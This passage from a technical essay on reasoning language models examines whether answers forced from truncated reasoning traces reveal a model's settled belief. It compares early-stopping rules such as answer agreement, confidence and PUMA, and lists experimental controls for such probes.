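Even a perfect suffix would reveal very little about the state, because a choice among four options carries at most two bits, while the state includes thousands of numbers at every layer and position. Very different states can therefore give the same answer. For example, a model that is about to find its mistake can give the same wrong answer as one that is not.

When asked for an answer every 64 tokens on one MATH-500 problem, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before it reached the correct answer, 46. Mo and colleagues ran the same checks on three traces for each of the 500 problems. In 736 of the 1,500 traces, the model gave the same answer repeatedly and later abandoned it, and 84.2% of those traces ended correctly. When three checks in a row first agreed without signs of hesitation, the answer was right 50.5% of the time, compared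 with 90.7% for the full traces.

Requiring more matching answers before stopping made premature stops less common but did not eliminate them. Across the two models and three mathematics tests, a rule that required 12 matching answers saved 32% of the tokens, but 10.6% of its stops were premature, keeping an answer that the model would later have changed. Of those 216 stops, 155 prevented a correction, 45 kept a wrong answer that the model would have replaced with another wrong one, and 16 preserved a correct answer that the model would have lost. With 24 or 30 matching answers, about 7% of stops were still premature, and the savings fell to 13% and 8%.

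*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as a difference between being ready to answer and having finished reasoning. In five models, 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer, so stopping earlier could have saved many tokens. But while the model is still reasoning, a final answer looks the same as one it will soon reject.

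Their own method, PUMA, looks for finished reasoning in the text. A small encoder compares each step with the previous one and flags steps that repeat earlier material. The program prompts the model for an answer only at a flagged step, and it stops the reasoning if the model is at least 98% confident and gives the same answer at the next flagged step without becoming much less confident. The table compares average accuracy on five tests, with the share of tokens saved in brackets.

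| Model | Full trace (%) | Stop when answers agree (%) | PUMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.0 | 35.1 (81.9) | 60.2 (35.6) |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.3 | 21.9 (83.7) | 64.7 (20.1) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 81.7 | 23.2 (90.9) | 82.5 (28.2) |

The agreement rule stops much earlier, which explains part of the contrast. PUMA's small gains over full traces also depend heavily on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, which count as much in the average as all 500 problems in MATH-500. The sounder conclusion is that the text contains information about whether the reasoning has finished that the answer alone does not.

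The answer's probability contains some of the missing information. Mo and colleagues separately varied what they recorded and where they cut, then looked for the largest saving that lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

| What the rule uses | Where it asks for an answer | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between answers | Mo and colleagues' own schedule | 0.2 |
| Agreement between answers | Breaks in the reasoning | 3.9 |
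| Confidence in one answer | Mo and colleagues' own schedule | 13.9 |
| Confidence in one answer | Breaks in the reasoning | 28.3 |

The confidence rule, from Yang and colleagues, also relies on truncated answers, so the use of truncated answers does not by itself explain the agreement rule's poor results. Repeated answers from one trace are weak evidence because each prefix contains nearly all of the one before, so an early mistake affects them all. A confident answer at a natural break is better evidence, though models can be confident and wrong.

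### A disposition, and when to call it a belief

A truncated answer measures a disposition, which is what the model would answer if someone stopped it at a given prefix with a given suffix. The fourth premise is true in this narrow sense, because the state determines the disposition and the test doesn't change the earlier hidden states. The premise is false if "where the model stands" means the answer the model has settled on or how far its reasoning has progressed.

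Boppana and colleagues call what they measure the model's beliefs. The word implies more than a single disposition. We would hesitate to say that someone believes the answer is 37 if they gave it only under pressure and gave 52 when we rephrased the question. We expect a belief to produce the same answer under different wordings, to survive a challenge that offers no new evidence, and to influence what the person does next.

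By this standard, many early answers in mathematics are not beliefs, because changing the suffix is enough to change them. Late answers in correct traces fit the standard better, since they mostly stay the same under both rewording and the adversarial suffix. Answers to easy factual questions also fit it better when a probe and the truncated answer agree from the start. Another test would be to ask the model to use the answer without stating it, for example by giving twice its value.

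A stable wrong answer can also reflect a belief, but most of those that Mo and colleagues examined by hand did not. They examined 134 cases in which repeated checks agreed on a wrong answer, and judged that the model had settled on that answer in 24.6% of them, that it had not settled on any answer in 56.7%, and that the answer was a product of the answer format in 18.7%. The cases came from one model with a limit of 3,072 tokens per trace and a rule that stopped it quickly, which probably raised the share of unsettled answers.

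### Controls and suitable models

A single truncated answer supports only a weak claim. These controls make it more credible:

| Control | Problem it detects |
|---|---|
| Take an answer with an empty trace and the same suffix | The question alone was enough |
| Record one token, or limit the reply and check it for further reasoning | The model did not stop |
| Search each prefix for the answer | The model may have copied it |
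| Use suffixes that differ in wording and format, and compare them prefix by prefix | The suffix favoured an answer |
| Reorder the options in multiple-choice questions | The model prefers a particular letter |
| Record the probabilities of all the candidate answers | The top answer barely led |
| Apply a probe to hidden states from before the suffix | The model worked out the answer after the cut |
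| Let the model continue freely from the same prefix | The model would have changed its answer |

Ballon and colleagues apply several of these controls, including the empty trace, single-token answers and full probabilities, but they compare their suffixes only through averages. Which controls matter most depends on the claim. An operator who wants to save tokens mainly needs to know whether the answer would have changed. A researcher who claims that the model reached its conclusion before writing it down also needs to search for copied answers and compare suffixes.

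The method works on any model that lets a researcher insert text into its reasoning and continue from there. These are now mostly models with public weights, such as DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions, Qwen3, gpt-oss, Magistral and Gemma 4. Their suitability varies. QwQ-32B, for example, often resumes reasoning after the marker, while Qwen3-14B rarely does. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) classifies early-stopping methods by whether they read a model's outputs, its hidden states or its text. Truncated answers need only the outputs, so a company could offer them for a closed model without releasing its weights. But companies usually hide the reasoning of closed models, so only they can run these tests.
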